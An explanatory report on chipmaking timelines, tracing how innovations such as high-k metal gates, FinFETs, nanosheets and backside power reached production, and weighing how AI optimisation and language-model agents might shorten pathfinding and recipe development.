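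When Intel announced its choice of materials for a new transistor gate in November 2003, Robert Chau had led a dedicated team on the problem for five years, according to Semiconductor Digest. Scoop's *Intel Researchers Develop Breakthrough Transistor Technologies To Fight Power, Heat Issues* reported that Intel said it was moving the work from research into development. Intel planned to introduce the new gate with its 45-nanometre process in 2007, and it did. Five early processors were already running operating systems in January of that year, Semiconductor Today reported. As with copper, active work continued through almost the whole interval. The industry had begun to worry about leakage through silicon dioxide in the mid-1990s, according to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*, and the search for a replacement started because silicon dioxide was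 nearing its limits.

### FinFETs, from one device to a production wafer

In a planar transistor, the gate lies flat on the silicon and controls the current only from above. As the gate gets shorter, more current leaks through silicon too deep for the gate to control. A fin avoids this because it is so thin that no part of it is far from the gate. The Berkeley team, led by Chenming Hu, made n-type fin transistors in 1998 and p-type ones with gates shorter than 50 nanometres in 1999. McLellan says that Intel worked with the team from the beginning and that people laughed at the idea at first.

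A factory has to make billions of fins of nearly the same width, and each fin must be narrower than the gate is long. At the time, production lithography could not print lines that narrow. The Berkeley researchers drew their patterns with an electron beam, which is far too slow for production. Engineers solved this problem with spacer patterning. They print a wider temporary line, coat its sides with a thin film, remove the line, and use the two remaining strips of film as a mask for two fins. The film's thickness sets the width of the fins, and fabs can control film thickness better than the width of a printed line.

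The early devices also sat on special wafers with a buried insulating layer, which a chipmaker would want to replace with cheaper, ordinary wafers. On an ordinary wafer, each fin stays attached to the silicon below, so engineers have to add doping (small amounts of other elements) at its base to block leakage. A thin fin also has high resistance where the current enters and leaves, and chipmakers lowered it by growing extra crystal on both ends in epitaxy machines.

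Fins also made measurement harder. With a planar transistor, engineers can learn much of what they need from the width of the gate as seen from above. With a fin, they also need its height, the slope of its sides, and the thickness of the films on them. One method is to shine light on a grid of identical fins and compare the reflected spectrum with spectra computed for different shapes. Engineers need to check the computed shapes against cross-sections under an electron microscope, and cutting a cross-section destroys the sample.

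The fin even changed how designers size a transistor. Its current depends on the effective width of the channel, which for n fins of height H and thickness T is

W = n × (2H + T)

In Intel's 22-nanometre process, the fins were 34 nanometres high and 8 nanometres thick, giving each a channel width of 76 nanometres. The fins were spaced 60 nanometres apart from centre to centre, so the channel was wider than the strip of wafer it occupied. But designers had been able to choose almost any width before, and now they could only use whole numbers of fins and had to redo their circuit libraries.

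Intel announced its version of the fin transistor in 2002 and combined it with high-k metal gates in 2006. It then kept planar transistors for its 45- and 32-nanometre processes. In May 2011 it announced fin transistors for its 22-nanometre process and showed a working processor the same day, so it must have committed to them well before that. TSMC followed with its 16-nanometre process in 2015.

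For some of these years, chipmakers did not adopt the FinFET because planar transistors were still good enough. They had little need for it between Hitachi's device in 1989 and Berkeley's in 1998. After that, strained silicon (which speeds up the current) and high-k metal gates kept planar transistors competitive. Intel's 2006 result came too late for the 45-nanometre process, which went into production a year later. The FinFET could perhaps have been ready for 32 nanometres, so lack of need delayed it by at most one generation, or about two years, at the end. Most of the remaining time went to solving problems with patterning, leakage and resistance.

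### Nanosheets and backside power

Nanosheets took much longer to reach production. When Samsung stacked its first channels in 2003, no company had yet sold a FinFET, and TSMC later built four full generations on fins, from 16 nanometres to N3. Most of the years up to about 2015 are best counted as waiting, although some laboratories worked on the idea throughout. At a course McLellan attended in 2015, two industry engineers predicted that 5-nanometre transistors would be much like FinFETs and that even gate-all-around might be too ambitious. Chipmakers did use fins at 5 nanometres.

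Most of the remaining active work was on etching and depositing material in hidden spaces. To make nanosheets, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into narrow strips, and etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon. It then deposits the gate insulator and metal in gaps a few nanometres high, where they can't be seen with a microscope from above.

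Backside power delivery reached production relatively quickly. After building the transistors, the fab bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, grinds away nearly all the original silicon and adds power wires from the back. The industry had already spent years making bonding and thinning reliable for other products, such as camera sensors, and the interval doesn't include that time. Intel also reduced its risk by testing the power wiring on a FinFET process it knew well before combining the wiring with nanosheets in 18A.

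### The ideas missing from the table

All five innovations succeeded, so their average lead time of about ten years is weak evidence about a new idea's prospects. Researchers made the first carbon nanotube transistors in 1998, the same year as Berkeley's first FinFET, but no chipmaker has put them in a leading-edge processor. In 2017, Gargini still expected them to win eventually.

Suppose ten ideas start in the same year. Five reach production after ten years, and five are still in the laboratory after 25. The successful ideas took ten years on average, but the average for all ten is at least 17.5 years and still growing. The table also leaves out materials that failed along the way to a successful innovation, such as polyimide and a later low-k insulator for copper wiring. Dating an innovation from its first demonstration means working backwards from the version that succeeded, which makes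 the path look more direct than it was.

### Candidates now in research

Several possible successors are partway along the same path. Stacked complementary transistors save area by putting the n-type transistor on top of the p-type one. Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulphide form sheets three atoms thick, which even a very short gate can control. Ruthenium could replace copper in the narrowest wires, because copper needs a barrier film that takes up a growing share of the wire as it shrinks. As Edelstein explains, a metal that conducts less well but needs no barrier could give a lower resistance overall.

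| Candidate | First demonstration | A recent result | Years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked complementary transistors | December 2020: Intel builds an inverter from stacked nanosheets | December 2025: TSMC reports ring oscillators and SRAM cells | 6 |
| Two-dimensional channels | 2011: a Swiss team makes a transistor from one layer of molybdenum disulphide | April 2025: Fudan University reports a processor with about 5,900 transistors | 15 |
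| Ruthenium wires | 2017 at the latest, when Edelstein listed it as a candidate | June 2025: imec reports lines spaced 16 nanometres apart | At least 9 |

Stacked transistors are the furthest along. TSMC has used them to build a 101-stage ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that shows how fast transistors switch in a circuit. If this counts as a near-product demonstration, the 2.5 to 6 years from the first table would put the first product between mid-2028 and the end of 2031. TSMC still plans to use nanosheets for A13 in 2029, which suggests the later end of that range.

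Fudan's processor is a big advance over single devices, but it ran at kilohertz speeds and its transistors were far larger than those in current chips. Two-dimensional channels therefore still lack a near-product demonstration after 15 years. The search for low-resistance wiring was still open in October 2026, when *어플라이드, 美 반도체 R&D센터 공개…삼성·SK 참여* (Kwon, 2026) listed such wiring for nodes beyond 2 nanometres among the subjects of TSMC's new joint research with Applied Materials.

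### What AI can shorten

AI can help materials research by predicting which materials are worth making and by running the experiments that tune them. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system identified about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. But a gate insulator also needs a high dielectric constant, low leakage, a clean boundary with silicon, and the ability to survive years of voltage and every later step in the process.

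A self-driving laboratory makes a sample, measures it, and uses an algorithm to choose the next experiment. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the Japanese company NTT to grow gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The system used sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a target and onto a wafer, and could change the temperature, the plasma power and the flows of argon and oxygen.

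Each film was assessed by its Urbach energy, a measure of disorder in a crystal based on how it absorbs light, with lower values being better. Only the temperature varied in the first seven runs. For the other 59, conditions were chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to find conditions that look either promising or informative. The best film came from run 56, with an Urbach energy of 182 millielectronvolts, compared with 280 for the best sputtered film in earlier literature. A repeat under the same conditions gave 184.

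The researchers then analysed the data and found that each setting could mostly be tuned separately, but temperature and oxygen also had to be adjusted together. A human experimenter who followed this rule matched the machine's best film after 65 runs and reached 163 millielectronvolts after 85.

At seven or eight runs a day, the automated system needed about eight working days to reach its best result. Doing 65 runs by hand, at about three a day, would take about 22 days, so the system was 2.7 times faster. Most of the speedup came from automation, which more than doubled the number of runs per day. The algorithm reduced the number of runs from 65 to 56, a factor of 1.16. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the algorithm, because the human started with a rule drawn from the machine's data. It also rests on a single search by each side.

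People still had to load the wafers and carry the films to the optical instrument, which robots could do. The lack of a finished device matters more for lead times, because the system produced only a film. When the researchers put electrical contacts on films grown under the best conditions, the resistance was too high for their equipment to measure. They consider this promising for some uses, but a transistor would need further work on doping. The study ends before the first demonstration on the scale of the first table.

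The effect on the five historical cases would have varied widely. Intel and others spent about four years, from 1999 to 2003, finding a workable gate stack. If AI had made that search 2.7 times faster, it would have taken 1.5 years, and high-k metal gates could have arrived in 5.5 years instead of 8. This estimate is rough because testing a gate stack means building transistors, which takes much longer than growing a film. IBM chose copper plating within months, so a faster search for a deposition method would have saved little time. Fins and nanosheets are mostly silicon, and their hard problems were in patterning, etching and filling.

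AI might save more time by ruling out a bad direction early. If a model had predicted in 1991 that polyimide would be too soft, and IBM had believed it, the team could have gone straight to silicon dioxide and perhaps saved two years or more. But even with faster materials research, a chipmaker still needs time for development after it commits, which took two to four years for copper and high-k. Faster research also doesn't help when chipmakers are waiting to adopt a new idea until the older technology reaches its limits, unless it makes the new idea good enough to replace the old one sooner.

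### Toolmakers and chipmakers in one building

Much of the delay in adopting copper came during the handover from research to manufacturing, which shared research centres try to shorten. Gargini had Intel work with imec when the institute's budget was still tiny. He thought imec did better than the American consortium Sematech, whose members worried about helping their competitors. He said imec had high-k metal gates working by 2007.

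The newest such centre is EPIC, which the American toolmaker Applied Materials unveiled in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2026. Its founding partners are Intel, TSMC, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix. Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* compares traditional chip research to a relay, in which research, tool development and pilot production happen in different places and each handoff causes a delay. At EPIC, engineers from Applied Materials and the chipmakers are supposed to do all three in parallel, on technology three to four generations ahead of production. Each chipmaker can have a private area with equipment that, according to Applied Materials, it couldn't install in its own fab until months or years later.

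Applied Materials' claims about how much time it will save have varied. In February it promised to cut the time to market by "several years" (Applied Materials, 2026). At the opening it said that the centre would shorten the path from concept to commercialisation to as little as six years, down from 10 to 12, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future*. *Applied Materials and TSMC Partner to Drive Semiconductor R&D Roadmap*, by analysts at Futurum Group, puts the current path at 10 to 15 years and describes the aim as roughly halving it. The much-quoted investment of $5 billion is a maximum, not the amount already spent, according to Holloway (2026), in *Applied Materials Opens EPIC Center, But $5bn Figure Is Fuzzy*.

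Better handovers alone would not have saved four to six years for copper. IBM's researchers and factory staff disagreed from about 1993 until the tests of 1995, so working together from the start might have saved two years, or somewhat more if the factory staff had objected to polyimide earlier. IBM was also a single company, whereas EPIC has to get competitors to share a building without sharing their secrets. Nobody can test the claimed saving soon, because if work on a new idea began at EPIC in 2026 and took six years, the first product would appear in 2032.

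## Pathfinding: choosing what goes into the node

Pathfinding takes place three to five years before high-volume manufacturing, according to a talk by Lars Liebmann of the Japanese toolmaker TEL, reported in McLellan's *IEDM* (2020). TSMC's A14 node roughly fits this timeline. The company was already setting up the baseline process four years before planned volume production, so it had probably made the main choices by then.

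### From targets to a frozen definition

The chipmaker starts with targets for power, performance, area and cost. For its A16 node, TSMC (2024) promised 8 to 10% more speed than N2P (an improved N2) at the same voltage, or 15 to 20% less power at the same speed, with up to 10% more density. The speed and power gains are alternatives because designers can use a better process either to make a chip faster or to reduce its power.

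The cost of a working chip is roughly proportional to wafer cost × chip area / yield. Suppose a new structure makes a wafer 15% more expensive and a chip 20% smaller. If yield stays the same, each working chip costs 8% less (1.15 × 0.80 = 0.92). But if the structure also lowers yield from 80% to 70%, each working chip costs about 5% more than it did without the structure.

Engineers then list candidate structures and simulate them. Technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software models the physics of a process step or a transistor, and engineers condense the results into equations simple enough for simulating whole circuits. They still need some real wafers, partly to calibrate the simulations. Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* says that imec's design kits for virtual chips at 2 nanometres and beyond use models based on simulations that imec calibrated with silicon data.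 The chipmaker also builds a few of the most promising candidates, or just their riskiest parts.

Next, engineers draw standard cells for each candidate. These are the small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, from which designers assemble a chip. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the rows available for wires. Shorter cells should give a smaller chip, but Liebmann found a case at 7 nanometres where wiring in a library of 7.5-track cells was so congested that the finished layout was larger than one with 9-track cells. Engineers therefore have to place and wire complete circuit blocks before they can compare candidates.

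In *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026), Benkhelifa, Mayr and colleagues took two candidates through all these steps in simulation. They compared nanosheets at a future node called A10 with stacked complementary transistors at its successor, A7. They drew 75 cells for each and used them to lay out a small AI accelerator.

| What they compared | Area of A7 relative to A10 | Speed of A7 relative to A10 |
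|---|---|---|
| Individual cells, on average | 24.3% smaller | 6.1% longer delay |
| Circuits before placement and wiring | 24.7% smaller | 13.2% longer delay |
| The finished accelerator layout | 24.7% smaller | 30% higher frequency |

Stacking makes each cell slower because it adds capacitance and makes the connections inside the cell more resistive. But the smaller chip needs 12% less wire in total, and in the finished layout that outweighs the slower cells. A team that evaluated only the cells would have wrongly concluded that A7 was slower.

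The area result follows almost entirely from the assumptions. A10 cells are 80 nanometres high (4 tracks of 20) with gates 46 nanometres apart, and A7 cells are 63 nanometres high (3.5 tracks of 18) with gates 44 nanometres apart. The ratio of A7 to A10 cell area is therefore (63 × 44) / (80 × 46) = 0.753, a 24.7% reduction before any simulation. Benkhelifa and colleagues also gave A7 a better insulator between its lower wires, so the speed gain isn't due to stacking alone. At the same voltage, the faster chip used about 75% more power.

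Once a candidate meets the targets, management freezes the node's definition, which consists of the transistor structure, the spacing of gates and wires, the main materials, the lithography for each layer and the draft design rules.

### Process and circuits together

Chipmakers used to define the process first and design circuits for it afterwards. According to McLellan, lead times were so long that the process was effectively fixed by the time circuit designers had results. Shrinking the dimensions alone no longer gives enough density, so chipmakers now choose the process and the cells together, an approach called design-technology co-optimisation.

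TSMC's NanoFlex came from this approach. It lets N2 customers mix short cells, which save area and power, with taller, faster cells in the same block, so the process has to support both heights from the start.

*PROBE3.0* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2023) divides the loop into three stages. Engineers model the process and its transistors, then build a trial PDK with a cell library, then design circuits with it. Feedback from the last stage to the first takes weeks to months, and each additional PDK adds weeks to months. Choi and colleagues automated much of the loop and tested their system on an invented 3-nanometre process. Moving the power wires to the back of the wafer and burying the power rails under the cells reduced area by up to 24% and power by up to 8%.

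Chin (2021) warns in *How DTCO Advances the Chip Design Process* that the feedback often comes too late to affect the baseline process. Chin works for Synopsys, which sells software for making early, simulated PDKs, but he gives a good example of a late change. If the process team changes the minimum spacing between a contact and a metal wire, cell designers may have to redraw their cells, which could change how designers place and wire the entire chip.

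Such a change requires more rework as more work is built on the old rule. During pathfinding, it requires another round of the loop. After the freeze, the foundry also has to reissue the PDK, and customers have to repeat part of their designs. After tape-out, customers need new masks and another lot, which at 2 nanometres typically spends about four months in the fab. A change that adds a process step can also alter which machines are needed for a fab already under construction.

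### Intel's 10-nanometre process

A chipmaker that introduces several new technologies in one node gets their benefits sooner, but any one of them can delay the rest. If each has an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance that all are ready on time is 64% for two technologies and 33% for five.

Intel planned to ship 10-nanometre processors in 2016. In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then its chief executive, postponed the first product to the second half of 2017. In April 2018 he postponed volume production from later that year to 2019. Intel shipped a small number of chips in 2018 and reached volume production in 2019 with its Ice Lake laptop processors, about three years late.

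Intel's 10-nanometre process was supposed to hold 2.7 times as many transistors per unit of area as its 14-nanometre process. To reach this density, Intel replaced copper with cobalt in the lowest wires, put gate contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, and used more elaborate patterning. In 2018 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed slow yield improvement on defects from multiple patterning, which Intel needed because it was not yet using EUV. His successor, Bob Swan, said in 2019 that Intel had set more aggressive goals just as progress was getting harder.

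The lack of EUV can't fully explain Intel's delay at 10 nm, because TSMC's N7 reached volume production in 2018 without it. The scanners of the time could print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. Spacer patterning halves that to 40, and a second round halves it again. Intel wanted its finest metal wires 36 nanometres apart, so it needed the second round. TSMC chose 40 for N7, so it needed only one.

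AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek* treats Intel's 10-nanometre node as a warning against making two major changes in one node. Intel's explanations put more weight on the density target and the patterning it required. Since Intel made all the changes together, outsiders can't separate their effects. The case is better evidence against setting overambitious dimensions than against combining any particular number of innovations.

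### Testing backside power separately

Intel wanted its next big step to include both nanosheets (which it calls RibbonFET) and backside power delivery (PowerVia). It considered PowerVia riskier, so its engineers built an internal process that combined the proven FinFETs of the Intel 4 node with the power and signal wiring planned for 20A, the node before 18A. If PowerVia had run late, Intel could have gone ahead with nanosheets alone. In the example above, a fallback like this raises the chance of having a usable node on time from 64% to 80%.

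The test chip, Blue Sky Creek, used two dies with four small processor cores each. Every die measured only 33.2 square millimetres, so Intel could get working chips despite an immature process. The cores came from a design for Intel 4, which gave engineers a direct comparison:

| | Intel 4 | Intel 4 with PowerVia |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the finest metal wires | 30 nm | 36 nm |
| Cell height | 240 nm | 210 nm |
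| Fins per transistor | 3 | 2 |
| Metal layers, without the outermost one | 15 | 14 on the front, 4 on the back |

In the PowerVia test, the cells were 12.5% smaller even though the finest wires were further apart. Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* (2023) reports that cells filled more than 90% of the area in large parts of the chip, voltage droop fell by more than 30%, and frequency rose by 6%. According to AnandTech, defect density was about two quarters behind Intel 4's.

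Heat and debugging worried the engineers most, because the transistors now sat between two sets of wires. At a given power, the chip ran about as hot as an Intel 4 chip. To test the new debugging methods, designers planted errors in the chip without telling the validation team, which found them. Ben Sell, who helped lead the work, told Intel's newsroom that debugging had probably been the hardest problem.

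All these results come from Intel, but they cover the right risks and include an unflattering finding, the lag in defect density. They couldn't show how PowerVia would behave with nanosheets. Intel had planned to start production of 20A and 18A in 2024. It later dropped 20A, and the first volume product to combine PowerVia and nanosheets, Panther Lake on 18A, arrived in January 2026. Testing PowerVia separately reduced its risk but didn't keep the combined node on schedule.

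### TSMC's order

TSMC spreads the same changes over several nodes. The A12, A14 and A16 entries below come from *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Node | Transistor | Power wires | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | First-generation nanosheets | Front | Late 2025 |
| A16 | First-generation nanosheets | Back | 2027 |
| A14 | Second-generation nanosheets | Front | 2028 |
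| A12 | Second-generation nanosheets | Back | 2029 |

A16 is essentially N2P with backside power, so engineers can look for the cause of most new problems in the power wiring. TSMC can also reserve the more expensive backside power for AI and data-centre chips and sell N2 and A14 to phone makers, who care more about cost and reusing old designs. Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14* relays a German report that most customers will skip A16.

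The disadvantage of introducing one change at a time is that customers who want backside power have to wait. In 2024, TSMC planned to start producing A16 in 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, now says the process will be ready in 2026 but customers will need volume only in 2027. If so, the later date reflects demand and is weak evidence about whether this approach prevents delays.

TSMC is similarly cautious about High-NA EUV. These scanners can print 8-nanometre features in one exposure, compared with 13 nanometres for current EUV machines, but they cost about $400 million each. With today's masks, they also cover only half the usual area per exposure. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* reports that TSMC will pilot larger masks in 2031 and use them in production by 2033.

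Intel plans to use High-NA for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028, which should avoid some multiple patterning and give Intel earlier experience with the machines. In October 2026, 张 reported Wei's response that the technology will be mature and cheap enough for volume production by 2030, and that adopting it later won't put TSMC at a disadvantage. Intel's experience at 10 nanometres gives some reason to doubt this, because a chipmaker that avoids a new scanner may need riskier patterning with the old one. But TSMC is targeting a modest density gain of about 20% for A14, so it has less need to push its existing scanners that far.

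Of these options, testing the riskiest change separately and keeping a fallback has the strongest case. The extra process takes money and engineers' time, but the test can run alongside transistor development without extending the critical path. Combining the changes in one product makes more sense for a company trying to catch up, as Intel was, than for one whose customers mainly want their chips on time.

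### Analysis, wafers and AI

Chipmakers don't publish how pathfinding time divides between analysis and waiting for wafers, so this example uses invented but plausible numbers. Pathfinding includes six rounds of simulation and circuit design at two months each, and two rounds of trial wafers at four months each. If the rounds run one after another, they take 20 months, of which 12 are simulation and design. If AI made those 12 months of work instantaneous, pathfinding would take 8 months, making it 2.5 times as fast. If the design rounds already run while the wafers are in the fab, pathfinding takes 12 months and AI could save only four.

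Pathfinding should therefore gain more from AI than the later stages, where full-flow lots take up more of the time. Some of the remaining time goes to agreeing on targets with customers. 张 quotes Wei as saying that more customers are involved in developing A14 than were involved in N2 at the same point.

The measured gains so far are in single tasks. *TOPCELL* (2026) describes a language model that arranges the transistors in a standard cell. For one cell with 12 transistors, the model found the best arrangement in 2 seconds, while an earlier search method took nearly 10 hours. The model was about 18,000 times faster, but a team with enough computers could run the earlier search overnight for a whole library of such cells. The model would matter more for larger cells, because the earlier method's search time grows exponentially with cell size.

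Characterising a library, which means simulating each cell's timing under many conditions, takes longer. *SetupKit* (2025) used active learning, in which an algorithm picks the most informative simulations to run. This cut the work for a set of 22-nanometre cells from 720 days to 290 on one processor core. On 100 cores, that would save about four days per library.

Machine learning can also search more options. Choi and colleagues trained a model to choose settings for artificial test circuits. The model could evaluate 12.3 million combinations in under ten minutes, but generating the training data first took about seven days on 50 software licences.

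TCAD is another target. *Accelerating NBTI Aging Evaluation via Physics-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2026) proposes a neural network to predict how transistors age, because conventional simulations must track microscopic defects over very long periods. In *Orthrus* (2025), an automated search over cells and process parameters for a 7-nanometre technology cut delay by 12.5% at the same power. This improvement could spare a team a round of the loop, but the reported gain is in circuit speed, not development time.

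The only claim of months saved comes from the supply side, in an article published by SEMI, the industry's trade association. The article promotes software that simulates a whole process flow, made by a subsidiary of the toolmaker Lam Research, as a way to bring new processes to market months earlier. None of these works compares how long pathfinding takes on a real node with and without AI.

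## Module development: making each process step work

After the chipmaker freezes the node's definition, its module teams look for machine settings that can produce it. For example, if the definition calls for a hole of a certain depth and width at some point in the flow, the etch team has to find the gases, pressures and powers that will make that hole on every wafer.

### What a recipe contains

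A recipe is the list of timed steps and settings that a machine follows to process a wafer. In a plasma etch, the settings include the chamber pressure, the flow of each gas, the wafer's temperature, and the power of the radio-frequency sources that ignite the plasma and drive ions into the wafer. Deposition recipes have similar settings.

Changing one setting usually affects several results. Engineers etch holes in silicon dioxide with fluorocarbon gases, which also leave a Teflon-like film on the mask and the hole walls. Too little film lets the mask erode and the hole bulge, while too much can stop the etch before it reaches the bottom. Oxygen removes some of the film, so adding it to deepen the hole may also widen it.

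An etch with 11 settings, each with 19 possible values, has more than 100 trillion possible recipes. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers typically test about a hundred. A conference abstract, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes nearly all chipmaking processes as "developed, not designed", because neither physics nor data has been good enough to calculate a recipe in advance.

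### From a first result to a process window

Engineers begin with a table of targets. For etching a deep hole, these might be the hole's depth, its width at the top and at its widest point, how much it narrows towards the bottom, the remaining mask thickness and the etch speed. They take a recipe from a similar step and run it on short-loop wafers, which carry only the films this step needs. Then they cut through the result, photograph the cross-section with an electron microscope, change a setting or two and repeat.

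Imaging the hole can take much longer than etching it. In *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (2024), Richard Gottscho, an executive at the etch and deposition equipment maker Lam Research, allows 12 to 120 hours for collecting the images and another 1 to 24 hours for extracting measurements from them.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Etch Processes Push Toward Higher Selectivity, Cost Control* describes two phases of work that remain after a recipe first meets every target. Engineers make the result uniform across one wafer, then repeatable over thousands of wafers with little drift. For this they need a wide process window, which is the range over which the settings can vary while the results stay within their limits.

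Suppose a hole's width must stay within 4 nanometres of its target, and each millitorr of pressure changes the width by 2 nanometres. The pressure can then be off by 2 millitorr in either direction. But if temperature variations already use up half the tolerance, the pressure can be off by only 1 millitorr. Two chambers whose gauges disagree by 1.5 millitorr would no longer both make good wafers from the same recipe. The team might then prefer a slower recipe that is half as sensitive to pressure.

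A fab runs the same step in many chambers, and engineers have to adjust each one until its wafers match those from the others. They also have to retune recipes as machines age. Keren Kanarik, who led Lam's study, said in Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023) that a recipe from three years ago would probably give a different result today.

### Toolmakers and chipmakers

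The toolmaker often does the first part of this work. A chipmaker sends it a specification, and the toolmaker's process engineers work in their own laboratory to find a recipe that meets it. The chipmaker's engineers then retune the recipe on their own wafers and test its repeatability. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that Lam has to show chipmakers that its equipment can do the job, so recipe development is also part of winning the order.

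Toolmakers can also tune several of their products to work together. Applied Materials said in its *DRAM and Advanced Packaging Master Class* (2026) that it had done this with a mask film, an etching machine and an electron-beam measuring machine, to help memory makers shrink their capacitors. But toolmakers usually don't know everything about the wafers, because chipmakers keep the exact materials in their film stacks secret. Only chipmakers can test a recipe with the rest of the flow.

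### Lam's recipe game

Kanarik and colleagues tested whether algorithms could develop a recipe more cheaply than engineers. They made the problem a game and simulated a single plasma etch, because real wafers would have cost too much and differences between wafers and machines would have made the players hard to compare.

Each player had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. For each recipe, the player chose 11 settings, and the simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of one or more recipes cost another $1,000 for operating the machine. Only about one in 35,000 random recipes met the target.

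Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They submitted an average of four recipes per batch and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best senior engineer met the target for $105,000, which became the expert benchmark.

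The three algorithms all used Bayesian optimisation, the method that also chose the growth conditions in NTT's self-driving laboratory. The most successful one fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested recipe. It then picked the recipe x with the lowest value of

μ(x) − b × σ(x)

where μ is the predicted distance from the target, σ is the uncertainty, and b sets how much the algorithm favours unexplored recipes. If b is 1, a recipe with a predicted distance of 7 ± 4 scores 3 and one with 5 ± 1 scores 4, so the algorithm tries the less certain recipe.

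Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run once its cost reached the expert's $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert, and 11 of those came from the Gaussian process. They let one run of another algorithm continue past the limit, and it needed $739,000. The algorithms had a poor start, though, because each run began with 32 random recipes. Those cost at least $33,000, so an algorithm could choose at most 36 recipes of its own before it reached the expert's total.

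The results changed when the expert played first and an algorithm took over at one of five points, labelled A to E, with the expert's data and a narrower range for each setting. A random recipe from the narrower range was about 90 times as likely to meet the target as one from the full range. After the earliest handover, at A, each algorithm still lost to the expert more often than it won. All three did best when they took over at C, where the Gaussian process reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000. Gottscho gives its success rate as 99%. The cost rose again with later handovers because the expert's extra recipes added more cost than they saved the algorithm.

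Kanarik and colleagues conclude that engineers are better at rough tuning, where they can draw on physics and experience, and algorithms are better at fine tuning, where several settings have to change together. The contrast between early and late handovers supports this and held for all three algorithms. The 50% saving is less certain to carry over, because it comes from one simulated etch and one expert's data, and it varied when other people played first. The game also ended once a single hole met its targets, so nobody had to find a wide process window or match two chambers.

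Bézard, an etch specialist interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering, thought machine learning was useful only for making a process repeatable over thousands of wafers, when engineers have plenty of data. Lam's results suggest it can help earlier. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that Lam was already using the method on real processes "with good results", but she gave no figures.

### Half the cost, but more than half the time

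In the same interview, Kanarik guessed that halving the cost might also halve the time. We can check this using the game's prices, which are $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch. At four recipes per batch, each batch costs $5,000 in total, so the expert's $105,000 paid for 21 batches, or 84 recipes.

The algorithm ran only one recipe per batch. If the expert spends H thousand dollars before handing over, and the whole run costs $52,000, the number of batches is

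H/5 + (52 − H)/2 = 26 − 0.3H

The number of batches matters because each batch can start only after the results of the previous one are in. Halving the number from 21 to 10.5 would require an H of almost 52, which would leave no work for the algorithm. With H below about 17, the hybrid would need more batches than the expert alone.

The last column below assumes half a day of machine time per recipe, Gottscho's figure for a real process, plus two days per batch for images and analysis. The two-day figure is invented but plausible.

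| Expert's spending before handover | Recipes | Batches | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105,000 (no handover) | 84 | 21 | 84 |
| $10,000 | 29 | 23 | 61 |
| $20,000 | 32 | 20 | 56 |
| $30,000 | 35 | 17 | 52 |
| $40,000 | 38 | 14 | 47 |

The hybrid always costs half as much, but it cuts the time by 28 to 44%, depending on the handover. The figure of four recipes per batch is an average over all the engineers. If the expert used three, the benchmark would rise to 26 batches, and a handover at $30,000 would cut that by 30% instead of 19%.

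An algorithm can also propose several recipes at once. It then learns a little less from each recipe, because it chooses the second before it has the result of the first, but the team waits for fewer rounds of images. Faster imaging would also save time. In his slides, Gottscho promotes a way of measuring the hole's profile in real time, which he says could make each cycle 100 times shorter. Without the two-day wait, the expert's 84 recipes would take 42 days, and the hybrid's 35 recipes, with a handover at $30,000, would take less than 18. The time would fall by as much as Kanarik guessed only if that wait were eliminated.

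### Language models on a simulated deposition tool

Unlike the algorithms in Lam's game, which started with no information about plasma, a language model has been trained on text about it. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 a simulated machine for atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts until it has covered the surface and then stops, so a long enough dose always adds the same thickness. The agent had to find doses that came close to this limit without wasting time.

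In the simplest version of the simulation, the growth per cycle is

G = G₀ × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

where G₀ is the limit, t₁ and t₂ are the dose times of the two gases, and k₁ and k₂ are their reaction rates. For a fast process with k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4 per second, doses of 0.2 seconds give only 42% of full growth, while doses of one second give 98%.

In most conditions the agents finished after an average of 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human experts use. They usually asked for two to four experiments at a time, so the fast process took three to six rounds. When a slow process started with doses that were far too short, o3 needed 26 experiments in eight rounds.

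The agents' answers varied from run to run, and half of them fell more than about 2% short of full growth. In one set of ten runs, three ended with dose times that the agent had never tested. The agents also had trouble recognising a process that doesn't limit itself. When the growth included a small unlimited component, o3 noticed the problem in only three of ten runs. In most of the other seven, it had not tried long enough doses. An engineer who trusted its answer when it missed the problem would have adopted a recipe whose film thickness depended on the exact length of the dose.

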